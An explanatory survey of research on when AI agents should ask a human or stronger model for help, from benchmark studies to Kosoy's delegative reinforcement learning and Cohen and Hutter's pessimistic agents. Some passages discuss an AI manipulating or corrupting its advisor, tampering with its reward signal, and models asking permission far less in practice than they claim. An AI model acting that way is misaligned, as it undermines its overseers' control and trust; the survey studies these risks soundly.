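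To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies to choose whether the agent or the mentor should act. They trained both on the test levels, which would not be possible in practice. One policy saw the screen, and asked the mentor in 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The other saw only the agent's internal features, and asked more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. Both policies scored higher than all the other methods and higher than the mentor playing alone.

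The second policy's behaviour suggests that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, no warning sign based on that network can show that the coin has moved. The agent was also able to ask only about its next action, although its mistake was about the goal. The mentor's answers steered it towards the coin without changing what it had learned, so it went back to heading right once the mentor stopped answering.

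### Why random requests are hard to beat

CoinRun might be an unusual case, so *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and tasks for a robot arm. In the problem it studies, called Yield and Request Control, a coordination policy decides at every step whether the agent or an expert acts, so it must also decide when the agent should take back control. The agent has mastered its training tasks but has never worked with the expert.

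Each step under the expert's control subtracts a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step from the agent's score. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, or 0.2 per step, and α is 0.5. The deduction is then 0.1 points per step. An agent that earns 10 points with 20 steps of help scores 8, while one that hands over the whole task scores 5. Since users may value an expert's time differently, the researchers combined results for several values of α.

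Most methods need a threshold, and the agent can't tune it with an expert it has never encountered. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulated the situation on the training tasks, using the trained agent as the expert and a weaker agent with less training as the one that needed help. They then ran the real test with the threshold that had worked best in the simulation. In most environments, this worked almost as well as choosing the threshold under the real test conditions.

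Even so, no method did best in more than three of the 19 environments, and random requests at a well-chosen rate beat more sophisticated methods in several. Confidence and indecision worked better than the anomaly detector in ten environments, the reverse of the result in CoinRun, so a warning sign that works in one task may not suit another. In ten environments, a policy trained under the test conditions did much better than any practical method. Danesh and colleagues conclude that comparing a single number with a threshold is too simple a rule for deciding when help is worthwhile.

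The experts were programs, and each step of their help carried a fixed penalty. A person's availability is less predictable, particularly if several agents share that person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who is only sometimes available and can't attend to every agent at once. While waiting for an answer, an agent can search existing records or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. It withdraws the question if the search succeeds. Asking early can therefore be useful even if the agent doesn't need the answer yet.

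### Help from a language model

A language model is always available, though its advice may be poor. Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, let a trained agent consult one while crossing a frozen lake, a grid with holes like the one in Dagenais and David's study. The warning sign was disagreement. At each step, the system ran the agent's network 100 times with a random fifth of its units switched off, which gave 100 slightly different sets of probabilities for the four moves. It then added two quantities:

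- how far the individual runs differ from their average, which should be high in unfamiliar states
- how undecided each run is on average, which should be high in ambiguous states

If the sum exceeded a threshold, a language model chose the next move. It received the positions of the agent and the goal, the contents of nearby squares and the agent's suggestion.

The sum doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty. If half the runs are sure of "left" and half are sure of "right", the first quantity is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the second is 0. If every run gives each direction 50%, the first is 0 and the second is 0.69. In general, the two add up to the indecision (entropy) of the averaged probabilities, so the system asks equally often in both cases, even though both moves may be good in the second.

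On maps of the size used in training, the language models did not meaningfully help the agent, and one made it worse. The results were very different when an agent trained on 8 × 8 maps had to cross smaller ones. The table gives the share of runs in which that agent reached the goal, for the two largest of the seven language models.

| Map | Agent alone | With a 32-billion-parameter model | With a 72-billion-parameter model |
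|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 × 5 | 1% | 87% | 86% |
| 6 × 6 | 0% | 69% | 75% |
| 7 × 7 | 0% | 58% | 68% |

Smaller models were unreliable. Those with 3 to 14 billion parameters almost never reached the goal, although one with 1.5 billion sometimes did.

These figures show the value of a good adviser, but they are little help in deciding when to ask, because the agent consulted the model at every step. Monteiro and colleagues credit the combination of agent and language model, since language models alone nearly always failed on the test maps. But they report that comparison only for maps of the familiar sizes, so it isn't clear how much the agent's own suggestions contributed on the small maps.

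### Consulting a stronger model

Language models increasingly work as agents, and a cheap model can save money by doing the routine work and consulting a stronger one when necessary. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate controller, ARIA, to decide whether to consult, rather than leaving that decision to the cheap model. ARIA decides before the next instruction, when work has stalled, and before the result is final. When consulted, the stronger model assesses the work and recommends next steps, so the requests are mainly for the next action.

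The controller ignores how confident the model says it is. It looks only at how far the work has got (four stages), whether the latest output shows an error (yes, no or no output yet) and whether the model has already received advice. This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 situations. For each one, the controller keeps the average result of consulting and of not consulting, where

result = (1 if the task succeeds, otherwise 0) − (price per consultation) × (number of consultations still to come, including this one)

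The penalty for consulting is set so that consulting at every opportunity subtracts about a tenth of the value of a solved task. If there were four opportunities, each consultation would subtract 0.025, so it would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points. The table compares ARIA with other ways of deciding, on software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line work (Terminal-Bench) and customer service (τ²-bench). Methods that consult during the work could do so at most four times per task, except where the cheap model decided for itself.

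| Who decides when to consult | Software repairs | Cost of the repairs | Command line | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the cheap model works alone | 18.0% | $11.48 | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| The cheap model | 29.3% | $15.77 | 30.0% | 87.5% |
| Chance | 28.0% | $17.33 | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| Fixed rules (at the start, when stuck, at the end) | 41.3% | $21.50 | 34.7% | 83.3% |
| Nobody: it consults at every opportunity | 34.0% | $21.39 | 35.3% | 87.5% |
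| ARIA | 48.0% | $22.09 | 34.7% | 93.3% |
| Nobody: the strong model does the work | 62.0% | $45.90 | 51.3% | 98.3% |

When the cheap model decided for itself when to ask, it asked only about once every two tasks, and about three quarters of its software and customer-service requests came in the final third of the work. ARIA consulted 2.8 times per software task. Consulting at random moments almost as often solved 20 percentage points fewer of these tasks, which shows that timing matters as well as quantity. On the more varied command-line tasks, ARIA did no better than the fixed rules, though it cost slightly less. ARIA had learned from the same kind of task it was tested on, and the best moments to consult differed between kinds. In software repairs, more than half of its consultations came just before the result was final, while in customer service most came in the middle.

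Consulting more often can make up for poor timing. When the model could consult up to ten times, it solved about 55% of the software tasks by consulting at every opportunity. That was more than ARIA solved, but it took nearly twice as many consultations. In customer service, the extra advice lowered the success rate.

In 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on software repairs, the main problem was that the cheap model ignored relevant advice, which a better rule for when to ask cannot fix. Sowietzki and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures, and human reviewers confirmed that in these cases the cheap model had received the advice but had not acted on it.

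### Learning how to question an expert

In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) worked on making answers easier to use. Their language-model agent plays Minecraft. It may try to mine stone by hand because it doesn't know it needs a pickaxe, or wander on the surface because it doesn't know that digging down is the best way to find stone. Both mistakes come from gaps in its knowledge of the world, so the study mainly tests questions about the world.

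The agent follows a fixed rule for when to ask for help. It first tries to correct itself, and asks after more than three failures. Only the skill of conducting the conversation is learned. A separate language model questions the expert, asks for missing details and turns the answers into a plan. The researchers trained this model by reinforcement learning on general-knowledge questions that require several linked facts, which it could look up. The training taught it to use a source of knowledge but nothing about Minecraft, where it questions a person instead.

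Ten people with experience with the game each helped with 15 tasks. In a simpler version, the agent showed them a log of its actions and used their advice directly.

| Method | Success, medium tasks | Success, hard tasks | Expert's time per hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 64% | 10% | – |
| Expert reads the log | 86% | 68% | 310 seconds |
| Trained questioner (7 billion parameters) | 94% | 78% | 122 seconds |
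| Trained questioner (32 billion parameters) | 96% | 82% | 79 seconds |

Most of the gain on hard tasks came from having an expert at all. The questioner added up to 14 percentage points and cut the expert's time by about three quarters. On one hard task, waiting for three failures instead of one reduced the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30% to about 10%, but waiting any longer made success much less likely because the agent could get into a situation it couldn't escape. Counting failures works on this task because the agent can detect when it has failed and can usually try again. In CoinRun, however, the agent had already passed the coin by the time it detected a problem.

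### Which facts are worth asking for?

The Minecraft agent asks when it is stuck, but a planner may have to ask before anything goes wrong, because its plan can look fine and still be impossible to carry out. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The request and the records omit facts that an "operator" knows. Only 9% of these facts change what the plan should aim for, so the benchmark mainly tests questions about the world.

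In each task, some facts matter and others only sound as if they do. For example, one of two vehicles may have to return by 10:00, which changes the best plan. A similar deadline for the other vehicle makes no difference, because the best plan meets it anyway. To measure a fact's value, the researchers first give every plan a loss, which is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, or 1 if nobody could carry it out. Then

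value of a fact = the smallest possible worst-case loss for a planner who doesn't know whether the fact holds

Suppose the best routes total 100 km without the first deadline and 120 km with it. The 100 km plan has a loss of 1 if the deadline applies. The 120 km plan has a loss of 0 if the deadline applies and 0.2 if it doesn't. The 120 km plan is the safest choice, so learning whether the deadline applies is worth 0.2. This is a worst-case version of a question's value to an assistance robot.

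A fact can also affect the outcome without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, a higher price for one syrup cuts the profit but doesn't change the best blend. The value of a fact also depends on which other facts the planner already has. In the driving task, a 25-minute limit per ride is worth nothing by itself, but 0.14 once the planner has the other facts.

Four recent language models tried all 43 tasks with a simulated operator. The table shows their average loss on the first plan and the shares of decisive facts and look-alikes they had learned by then.

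| Model | Loss with all facts given | Loss when it had to ask | Questions per task | Decisive facts learned | Look-alikes learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.03 | 0.60 | 8.2 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.06 | 0.80 | 3.9 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.26 | 0.82 | 5.9 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 3% | 0% |

The models planned fairly well when they were given all the facts, but when they had to ask for them, 58% to 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out. Asking more questions did not solve the problem. On most of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions and learned 37% of the decisive facts, compared with 39% of the facts that only looked decisive. It evidently asked about things that sounded important without working out which answers would change its plan.

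The rules made asking harder than it often is in practice. The operator answered only questions about specific objects, so "Are there any other constraints?" got no answer. A helpful colleague might well respond to that question by naming the missing constraint.

But real people were also less forthcoming when correcting an agent. In 79 sessions with 19 people as operators, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it. Often they wrote only that the plan was wrong. A language model playing the operator without special preparation left that fact out 7% of the time. Tang and colleagues therefore based the simulated operator in their main test on the human replies. An agent that has practised only with obliging simulated users may not learn to ask a follow-up question when a real person gives a short reply.

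### Asking for permission

Sometimes an agent knows every relevant fact and should still ask, because it doesn't know whether the user would approve. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files. The agent can reasonably move a file to the Trash, but it should ask before deleting one permanently. That question is about what the user wants, so of these experiments, this one comes closest to having the agent ask about the goal.

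Ten language models judged actions like these in 156 short scenarios, choosing whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. When the instruction no longer covered the action, every model's willingness to act fell by at least 78 percentage points. Among three human judges, the share of votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. The models' answers also depended on the format of the question. Switching between equivalent formats changed how often one model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points.

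The models then carried out some of the same tasks with simulated tools. Every model asked less often than its judgements had suggested, and one model's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Three of the models followed a written policy almost perfectly when it stated what to do, so the problem was not a general inability to follow rules. A test that only asks a model whether it would check with the user can therefore make the model look more careful than it is.

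When a model did ask, the researchers replied with a plain "yes". This settled 97.5% of simple requests for permission but worked much less reliably when the model also asked for a missing fact, which a "yes" does not supply.

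## What must an agent assume about a teacher to whom it hands over choices?

Most of the agents in the previous section could try again after a mistake. But an agent that might make an irreversible mistake can't safely learn by trial and error. It can leave the risky choices to a teacher only if the teacher is reliable in the right way.

### Two worlds and a trap

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two imaginary worlds. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b takes the agent to a state where it gets 0 forever, whatever it does. In the second, the effects of a and b are swapped. A state like this is called a *trap* because it permanently lowers the reward the agent can get.

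An agent without help has to choose its first action before it has seen any difference between the worlds. If it chooses a with probability p, its average loss over 1,000 steps is 1,000 × (1 − p) in the first world and 1,000 × p in the second. These add up to 1,000, so its average loss is at least 500 in one of the worlds. This loss grows in proportion to the length of the run, and no algorithm can avoid it, because the agent can find out which action is safe only by taking one.

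Researchers who prove limits on regret usually avoid the problem in one of two ways. Some assume that there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes, and either return the agent to the start after each one or compare it, in each episode, with the best policy from wherever it is. This last comparison understates the damage a trap does. Suppose the best policy earns 1 per step, and an agent falls into a trap on the first of 1,000 steps, which are divided into ten episodes of 100. The agent loses 1,000 compared with the best policy. Measured by episode, it loses 100 in the first and nothing in the other nine, because no policy could earn anything from inside the trap.

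Algorithms with such guarantees keep exploring, so in general they eventually enter every trap they encounter. Kosoy considers this unacceptable for an agent that controls a spacecraft or performs surgery, unless it can train in a simulation that captures everything relevant. The agent needs knowledge it can't safely gather itself. For any task a person can do, somebody already has this knowledge, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down.

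### Handing over a single step

In Kosoy's solution, *delegation*, the agent either chooses each action itself or lets an advisor choose it. The action has the same effect whoever chooses it, and the agent sees both the choice and the result. Clouse's learner asked for help in the same way, but without a proven limit on regret.

In the two worlds above, the agent needs to delegate only once if the advisor knows which action leads to the trap. After that, it copies her choice and loses nothing.

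The advisor and the agent must be able to take the same actions. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* gives the example of a person and an AI system that can press the same keys on a keyboard. A person and a robot cooking onion soup together fit the model less easily, because moving a human arm and moving a robot arm are different actions, and both can happen at once.

### When only the advisor knows the reward

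*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017) studies an agent that doesn't know how the world works or what the reward is. The advisor knows both, which makes this a special case of the assistance game. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each describing a possible world, a reward function and how the advisor would behave. It never sees the reward, so it has to learn what is good from the advisor's choices.

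Her mistakes must therefore become rarer the more they cost. Let loss(a) be the share of the attainable reward that action a gives up even if every later choice is perfect. The condition on the advisor is

P(a) ≤ P(her most likely action) × exp(−β × loss(a))

Here β is a rationality parameter, as in the first section. The teacher must be most likely to choose the best action, because any action with a positive loss has to be less likely than the best one.

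How large β must be depends on the *planning horizon* t, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. (The discount factor is e^(−1/t).) Kosoy illustrates this with three actions:

- **Trap:** earns 0 now and for ever, so the loss is 1.
- **Idle:** earns 0 for one step and changes nothing else, so the loss is about 1/t.
- **Reward:** earns 1 for one step, so the loss is 0.

The table shows an advisor who makes mistakes as often as the condition allows, with β = t^(2/3).

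| t | β | Trap, relative to reward | Idle, relative to reward | Earned if she makes every choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44) | 0.905 | 52% of the maximum |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | e^(−10,000) | 0.990 | 50% of the maximum |

The teacher practically never enters the trap, but she idles almost half the time, so an agent that always delegated to her would miss about half the reward. The agent can instead watch her until it knows which action she chooses most often, then take that action itself.

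The number of observations needed to tell two similar frequencies apart grows with the inverse square of the difference between them. Here that number is roughly 400 for a horizon of 1,000 steps, 40,000 for a million and 4 million for a billion, so it falls from 40% of the horizon to 4% and then to 0.4%.

### Where the two-thirds comes from

Kosoy proves that the agent's share of lost reward shrinks to zero as t grows, provided that β grows faster than t^(2/3) and the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. In the proof, the agent delegates whenever every action has an expected loss above a certain limit. A reader of the post explained the exponent by looking at how this limit affects two costs. If the limit is 1/(β × t^y), the costs are, apart from constant factors:

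- **Acting alone.** The agent accepts a loss of up to 1/(β × t^y) on each of about t steps, which adds up to t^(1−y)/β.
- **Delegating.** The agent delegates about t^(2y) times, and each delegation costs about 1/β, which adds up to t^(2y)/β.

Delegating adds so little loss on average because the advisor rarely makes high-loss mistakes. A mistake with loss L contributes at most L × exp(−βL) to the average loss, and this product never exceeds 1/(eβ) for any L.

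A higher y makes the agent more careful when it acts alone, but it also has to detect smaller differences in the advisor's behaviour, so it delegates more. The losses from acting alone and from delegating grow equally fast when 1 − y = 2y, which gives y = 1/3. Both are then t^(2/3)/β, which shrinks to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

The noisily rational teacher from the first section easily meets this condition. Her action values are totals over about t steps, while the losses here are fractions of such a total, so a fixed rationality parameter on her scale corresponds to a β proportional to t.

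A teacher who presses the wrong key once in a million times, no matter how much depends on the choice, violates the condition if the horizon is long enough.

### Can the advisor fall into the trap?

A commenter on the post objected that even a noisily rational advisor has some chance of entering the trap. If that chance is p, the average loss over t steps is at least about p × t, so regret grows in proportion to t after all.

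Kosoy replied that this is true if p is fixed. In the theorem, however, the designer chooses the horizon in advance, and both the agent's policy and the advisor's depend on it. The longer the horizon, the more reward a trap would destroy and the less likely the advisor is to enter it. Because p shrinks towards zero, p × t grows more slowly than t. The theorem doesn't guarantee that one fixed agent could run forever without falling into a trap.

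Another reader wondered why the agent wouldn't always ask, given that some action might be disastrous. Kosoy answered that losses in the model are finite. At worst, the agent loses everything it could have earned within its horizon, so it can accept a small enough risk of that outcome.

### Corrupted and mistaken advisors

An advisor can also stop being a useful guide if someone sabotages the channel between her and the agent, or if the agent manipulates her. The 2017 theorem allows for such corruption if the agent can avoid it for a long time without giving up much reward. But the advisor must then avoid it as if a corrupted agent would do the worst thing possible forever. Kosoy calls this requirement much too strong, because by the time corruption happens, the agent might know enough to notice it and continue without her.

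Kosoy's *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* (2017) relaxes the requirement. The advisor may behave in any way once corrupted, as long as only an action she would never take herself can corrupt her. The agent then avoids that action too.

The new version also covers partial corruption, in which the advisor becomes less accurate. She must make up for this by being especially averse to the actions that lead to it. Suppose the horizon is 1,000 steps, and one early action corrupts her so that she underrates the loss from every later action by up to 0.01. She must then avoid the corrupting action as strongly as if it would lose about ten times the total available reward. Her aversion has to be this strong because small errors of judgement affect so many later steps.

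A more basic problem is that the theorem treats the advisor as if she knew how the world works. Kosoy concedes that this is unrealistic, but shows that the agent can use her beliefs instead if it assumes they are *calibrated*, meaning that when she is 90% sure of something, she is right 90% of the time. If she is 90% sure that action a is safe and b is a trap, the agent learns to take a, and one time in ten a turns out to be a trap. Over a long horizon, the agent does about as well as the best policy according to her beliefs. From her point of view, building such an agent is the best available plan, even though it isn't safe.

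### When the agent sees the reward

In *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent sees its reward and can judge for itself how good an outcome is. The advisor then has to do much less. Kosoy calls her *sane* if she meets two conditions in every state:

1. She never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run.
2. She takes an action that is best in the long run with a probability of more than ε.

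In the example with three actions, an advisor who idles 99% of the time and takes the rewarding action 1% of the time is sane for any ε below 1%. An agent that can't see the reward would conclude that the advisor wants it to idle, while one that can see the reward needs about 100 delegations, on average, to see the rewarding action once.

MIRI's *New paper* (2019) announced the resulting algorithm ahead of a workshop on safe machine learning. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies AI safety, and Kosoy was one of its research associates.) The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each of which describes how actions change the state and how the advisor behaves. It assumes that she is sane under all of them. It then works as follows:

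1. At the start of every interval of T steps, draw one hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities.
2. At each step, find the best action under that hypothesis.
3. Check whether the advisor would sometimes take this action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, it can't lead to a trap under any of them, so take it.
4. Otherwise, delegate.
5. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and any choice the advisor made.
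6. Discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates when no action passes.

For example, suppose a delivery robot can cross a river by a long road or a short bridge. Under the first hypothesis, the bridge is sound and the advisor uses it for 10% of trips. Under the second, the bridge would collapse and she never uses it. When the robot draws the second hypothesis, it takes the road, which passes the check because she sometimes uses the road under both hypotheses. When it draws the first, it would take the bridge, but the bridge fails the check because she never uses it under the second hypothesis, so the robot delegates the choice to her.

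If the advisor takes the bridge even once, the second hypothesis is impossible, and the robot uses the bridge from then on. Each time she takes the road, the odds that the bridge is sound fall by a tenth. With η at 0.05, the robot rules out the bridge after 28 such trips. If the bridge is sound, there is a 5% chance that the robot rules it out anyway and never uses the shortcut. Without the threshold, the robot would never be completely sure and would keep delegating now and then.

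The agent doesn't need to see the advisor act in every situation first. If all bridges of one type are equally strong under its hypotheses, it can learn about the others from a single crossing. But when it discards hypotheses, the agent may drop the true one and then mistake a dangerous action for a safe one. The probability that this ever happens is at most η × (N − 1).

### How much the guarantee costs

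The designer has to choose T and η. Kosoy bounds the lost share of reward by adding up four terms, which are, apart from a constant factor:

| Source of the loss | Share of reward |
|---|---|
| Discarding the true hypothesis | ηN |
| Changing plans between intervals | m / T |
| Following a wrong hypothesis while learning | √(T × ln N / (ηt)) |
| Delegating | T × ln N × (1/ε + k) / (η²t) |

Here k is the number of actions, and m measures how much the agent can lose through a recoverable mistake. Lowering the threshold η makes the agent less likely to drop the true hypothesis but makes it delegate more. With a longer interval T, the agent changes plans less often but spends longer on each wrong hypothesis. If T grows as t^(1/4) and η shrinks as t^(−1/4), all four terms shrink as t^(−1/4). For a horizon of 100 million steps, this suggests intervals of about 100 steps and a threshold of about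 1%.

After adjusting T and η for the other quantities too, Kosoy obtains a limit that holds whichever hypothesis is true:

share of reward lost < C × N^1.5 × [ln N × (1/ε + k) × (m + 1) / t]^(1/4)

where C is an unspecified constant. The number of delegations is also unlikely to be much more than

N^1.5 × [ln N × (1/ε + k)]^(3/4) × t^(1/4)

The agent can manage with few delegations because it learns from each one. It delegates only when its remaining hypotheses differ on what the advisor might do, so her choice helps the agent tell them apart. Because its initial uncertainty is limited, it can observe only a limited number of informative choices.

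If the horizon becomes 16 times longer, the limit on the lost share halves and the limit on the number of delegations doubles. Having four times as many hypotheses raises both limits at least eightfold, and the horizon would then have to be more than 4,000 times longer to bring the limit on the lost share back down.

Suppose there are four actions, ε = 0.1, and C and m are both 1. With two hypotheses, the first limit on the agent's loss falls below a total loss after about 1,200 steps. With 100 hypotheses, this takes about 10¹⁴ steps. These are worst-case limits, and an agent may do much better, as the robot at the bridge does. But they don't show that the method is practical when an agent has many hypotheses.

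### What the agent gains by seeing the reward

The two frameworks compare as follows:

| | Reward hidden | Reward visible |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor's best action | Must be her most likely one | Needs a probability above ε |
| Her chance of entering a trap | Tiny, and smaller for longer horizons | Zero |
| Possible worlds | Very general | A finite number of states |
| Delegations | About t^(2/3) | About t^(1/4) |
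| Total reward lost | About t^(2/3), if β grows in proportion to t | About t^(3/4) |

When the reward is hidden, the advisor's choices are the agent's only evidence of what is good, so the best action has to stand out among them. An agent that can see the reward can learn from a much less competent advisor, because it uses her choices mainly to learn what is safe and can work out the rest itself. However, the framework with a visible reward is stricter about traps, where it allows the advisor no mistakes.

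It also fails in some worlds with unlimited memory. Kosoy gives an example with actions a, b and "commit". The agent earns no reward until it commits. If it commits after 100 steps, it earns rewards for the next 100, at a rate equal to the share of a's among its earlier choices. In a second world, the rate equals the share of b's. An advisor might flip a coin between a and b until it is time to commit. She seems sane, because each wrong choice loses her only one step's reward.

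The teacher behaves the same way in both worlds, and the agent learns which world it is in only after committing, when it is too late to change course. If the agent also divides its choices evenly, it earns 50 of the 100 possible rewards. This couldn't happen with a small, finite set of states, because the state could not record how often the agent had chosen a or b over an ever longer period. The next section covers guarantees for infinite state spaces.

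### Dangers the advisor can't prevent

A sane advisor never lowers the long-term reward. This assumption is too strong if a disaster is already approaching, because every step of delay then carries some risk. To satisfy it, the advisor would have to know the quickest way to prevent the disaster, in which case she would have little need for the agent.

Kosoy's *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (2017) divides the uncorrupted states into dangerous and safe ones. In dangerous states, the advisor may lose long-term value at a low rate. In one example, the agent has to enter a secret code of n binary digits to reach safety. Each step before that carries a 1/n⁵ risk of disaster, and entering a wrong code is also disastrous. The advisor adds and deletes digits at random, but she usually recognises a wrong code and doesn't enter it. When the code is right, she has a fair chance of entering it.

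With 30 digits, the advisor would need about a billion steps to find the code by herself. Each step carries a 1 in 24 million risk of disaster, so she would almost certainly fail. An agent that knew the code would need about 30 steps. The learning agent doesn't know the code, but it has a short list of candidates, and it can build each one and let the advisor decide whether to go ahead. Kosoy proves that as n grows, the agent's chance of disaster approaches zero while the advisor's approaches one. If the list contains the right code, the agent needs the advisor only to recognise the solution.

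### Would a person know which actions are catastrophic?

In an online discussion of Kosoy's research programme, a critic questioned why anyone should expect a human advisor to avoid every catastrophic action. The advisor might act sensibly on her own, but not after an AI system has changed the situation. For example, the system might be halfway through building a nuclear reactor when it hands a choice to an advisor who doesn't understand reactors.

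Kosoy agreed that this is a real problem and suggested that the advisor keep a diary of her reasoning, with the model treating the diary as part of the environment. The advisor would never build a reactor without first reading or writing an explanation of how it works, so an agent that takes only actions she might take would have to write an explanation too. The critic remarked that this amounts to requiring transparency. Kosoy answered that transparency would then follow from the framework and wouldn't need a separate technique. The diary isn't part of any of the theorems. Kosoy also conceded that an agent could manipulate the advisor by writing down every argument for a plan and none against it.

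Rohin Shah doubted that traps are the main danger. He worried more about an AI system that works against people on purpose than about one that causes a catastrophe by accident. Kosoy replied that many deliberate catastrophes also come from ignorance. For example, an agent might tamper with its reward signal because it doesn't know that the altered signal no longer measures what people want. A version of the algorithm treats states where the signal has been altered as traps that give no reward, and the agent avoids them because the advisor does.

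Shah also asked whether delegation offers any safety beyond having a person review every action. Kosoy said that the current version is more or less a form of such a review that takes less effort. It therefore has the same weakness, which is that the reviewer can miss something. In Shah's example, the advisor doesn't realise that a complicated gadget is a self-replicating robot. Kosoy replied that a suitably cautious advisor would never build a gadget she didn't understand, so the agent wouldn't either.

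Shah and Kosoy disagreed most about the list of hypotheses. Shah thought finding the right hypotheses might be the main difficulty. Kosoy argued that any highly capable system would need good hypotheses about the world, including the people in it, so modelling the advisor adds little difficulty. Shah was not convinced, and didn't expect future systems to have an explicit list.

*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* adds that no list can contain a complete description of the real world, because that description would have to include the computer that runs the agent. Kosoy and Alex Appel have since worked on hypotheses that predict only some parts of the world.

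Kosoy has also looked for ways to require less of the advisor. In a scheme from 2021, the advisor works on a task and regularly estimates their chances of succeeding or failing within the next hour, day or month without further help. The agent learns which actions tend to improve these estimates and takes over when it expects to do better than the advisor. The advisor no longer has to avoid every trap, but their forecasts must be well calibrated. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes Physicalist Superimitation, a different proposal for learning a user's values.

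## Can an agent learn from a mentor without fatal mistakes and then manage alone?

Kosoy's guarantee for an agent that sees its reward requires a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses. But a robot in the real world rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. Later researchers have dropped these limits in two ways, both using agents that can consult a *mentor*, a teacher who shows on request which action she would take. One kind of agent considers infinitely many possible worlds and plans for the worst of the plausible ones. The other applies what it learned in one state to similar states, and asks the mentor when it knows of no similar state.

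### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that sees its reward but doesn't know how the world works. It starts with a list of *world models*, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and earn after any series of actions. The list may be infinite, as long as the models can be numbered and the true one is among them. The agent updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule and then plans in three steps:

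1. Take the most probable models, one after another, until their total probability exceeds β.
2. Value each plan by what it would earn under the least favourable of these models.
3. Choose the plan with the highest value.

Here β measures the agent's pessimism, not the teacher's rationality. The delivery robot from the previous section, which can cross a river by a long road or a short bridge, might have three models, with values on a scale from 0 to 1:

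| World model | Probability | Value of the road | Value of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge is sound | 60% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Bridge is sound but slow | 30% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Bridge collapses | 10% | 0.5 | 0 |

A robot that averaged over the models would value the bridge at 0.78 and take it. With β at 0.8, the pessimistic robot considers only the first two models, values the bridge at 0.8 and takes it too. With β at 0.95, it has to include the third model, so it values the bridge at 0 and takes the road.

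By itself, this last robot would never find out that the bridge is sound. To decide whether to ask the mentor for help, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. It asks for help when that reward exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random margin. It also asks whenever all its plans have a worst-case value of 0.

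Suppose the robot is sure that the mentor would take the bridge, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the robot draws the first model, the mentor's way is worth 0.4 more than the road, so the robot asks 20% of the time. It asks 15% of the time if it draws the second model and never if it draws the third. Overall, it asks 16.5% of the time. Once the mentor has crossed safely, the third model is ruled out, and the robot starts to use the bridge by itself.

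### Leaving every first time to the mentor

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as a warehouse robot blocking the fire exit. If β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof uses a gloomy model that matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Before the event, no observation can distinguish the two, so the gloomy model's probability stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. If β is high enough to keep the gloomy model in the agent's set, every plan that causes the event at once has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then chooses another plan or asks. The theorem gives

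P(agent is the first to cause the event) ≤ (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the initial probability of the true model, and c is the gloomy model's probability as a fraction of that. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, the designer needs a β of 0.9999999 to keep the risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which would raise w. The event must also be simple enough for the agent's models to check whether it has happened.

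One such event is the agent taking an action that the mentor would never take. The probability that this ever happens approaches zero as β approaches 1, provided that the models can check for such actions. As Kosoy argued in reply to Shah, such a mentor can protect against dangerous plans even if she wouldn't recognise the danger when reviewing them.

However, the theorem applies to any unprecedented event, good or bad. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore leaves even a harmless shortcut to the mentor if nobody has tried it.

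### How well does the pessimistic agent do?

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's own plan eventually becomes worth at least as much as following the mentor, and that the probability of asking her falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In their example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, so she averages 0.75. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however high β is. Cohen and Hutter expect agents to outperform human mentors in complex worlds too, arguing informally that people often overlook patterns that their observations make 99% certain.

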